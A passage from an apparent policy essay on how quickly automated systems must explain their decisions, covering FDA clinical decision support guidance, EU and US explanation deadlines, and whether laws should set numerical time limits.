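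| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

In the last pair, urgency may not be the only reason for the difference. The urgent program also analyses near real-time measurements from the patient's body, and that alone can bring software under FDA oversight.

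A faster explainer would not change the result in any of these cases. The FDA looks at how urgent the decision is, so an explanation that appears in two milliseconds does not help if the doctor has no time to read it. In terms of the decision-window rule, the agency is concerned with the time needed to read and act, not the run time.

Developers can also prepare in advance much of the information that the FDA recommends showing doctors, such as how they built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. The software only has to produce the patient-specific information for each case, such as how the patient's records match a treatment guideline or which test result is missing. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first, which would shorten reading time.

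The FDA left "time-critical" undefined in 2022 and again in 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change in 2026 was to move the time-critical test from the third criterion to the fourth. The move makes sense, because lack of time can stop a doctor from reviewing a recommendation. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether a program that predicts a problem in the next three days is time-critical.

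The 24 hours in the FDA's example are how far ahead the program predicts, not a general cut-off or the time the doctor has to think. A doctor told in the morning that a patient may have a heart attack by the next day might have an hour to review the reasons, or might have to act within minutes.

### Should the law set a number?

These provisions use dates, general words such as "effectively", or no time limit at all:

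| Provision | What the organisation must give | By when | Is computing time mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Statement of reasons for a restriction | The date the restriction starts | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Written reasons for a suspension or similar decision | Without undue delay, and at the latest the day it takes effect | No |
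| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Reasoned reply to a request for review | Two weeks | No |
| Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit, or notice of the right to them | 30 days from a completed application; if she has to ask, 30 days from her request | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to interpret, override and stop the system | While the system is in use | No, though Article 13 covers computing resources |
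| FDA guidance | A basis that a clinician can independently review | Before the clinician relies on it | No, but it considers the clinician's time |

Lawmakers could go further and set a limit in seconds. The main argument is that it would be easy to enforce. An inspector can time an explanation, and a hospital can write the limit into a contract with a supplier. Under a general standard, the organisation itself judges whether its staff have enough time, and it may prefer not to slow its work. A number would also reduce the kind of uncertainty that Covington describes.

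BEUC comes closest to supporting a numerical limit, but only for refusals to explain. The FDA takes a functional approach, in which compliance depends on whether a person can do what the rule requires. The agency doesn't argue against numerical limits in its guidance, so the objections below are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

No single time limit suits every use. Ten seconds might suit a loan officer but would be too long for a mobile network and needlessly strict for a teacher with days to spare. Lawmakers could set a different limit for each use, but they would have to keep the list up to date.

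Companies could also speed up explanations by lowering their fidelity. The sampling in the earlier 20-feature example took 3 minutes 20 seconds. A 10-second limit would leave time for only a twentieth of it, so the typical error would be about 4.5 times as large (the square root of 20).

Suppose the full calculation has a typical error of 1 point, and the true scores are 25 for the old debt and 20 for the missed payment. The full calculation would almost never rank them in the wrong order. The 10-second version would misrank them about one time in five, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The applicant might then spend months fixing the less important problem.

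The bank could avoid this by spreading the work over 20 processors, so a rich company could more easily meet a limit without losing accuracy. Or it could stop computing attributions and instantly show an uninformative sentence. To prevent that, a time limit would need to come with a minimum standard of fidelity, and researchers disagree about how to measure fidelity.

What the limit measures also matters. A limit on run time would not have helped the loan applicant, while a limit on explanation delay would also have covered the delays from the queue and the clerk. A limit on the average would be a poor choice, because a system such as POEM can have a low average and still keep some users waiting for minutes.

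A functional standard avoids most of these problems but is easier to dodge, because "effective oversight" could mean very little if a bank only has to assert that its officers have time to think. The law could combine the two approaches by requiring each organisation to set its own time limit for each use, justify it and keep records showing whether it works. The bank might promise reasons within 15 seconds in 99 percent of cases, since its officers take about a minute per file.

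An inspector could then compare the time each explanation appeared with the time of each decision. If the officers had confirmed 300 of 1,000 refusals before the reasons reached the screen, the bank's review would be hard to call effective, whatever the average run time of the explanations. The other 700 would need further checking, because officers may not have read the reasons on their screens. The FDA suggests usability testing for some medical software, and watching a sample of loan officers at work could similarly help establish whether they read the reasons.
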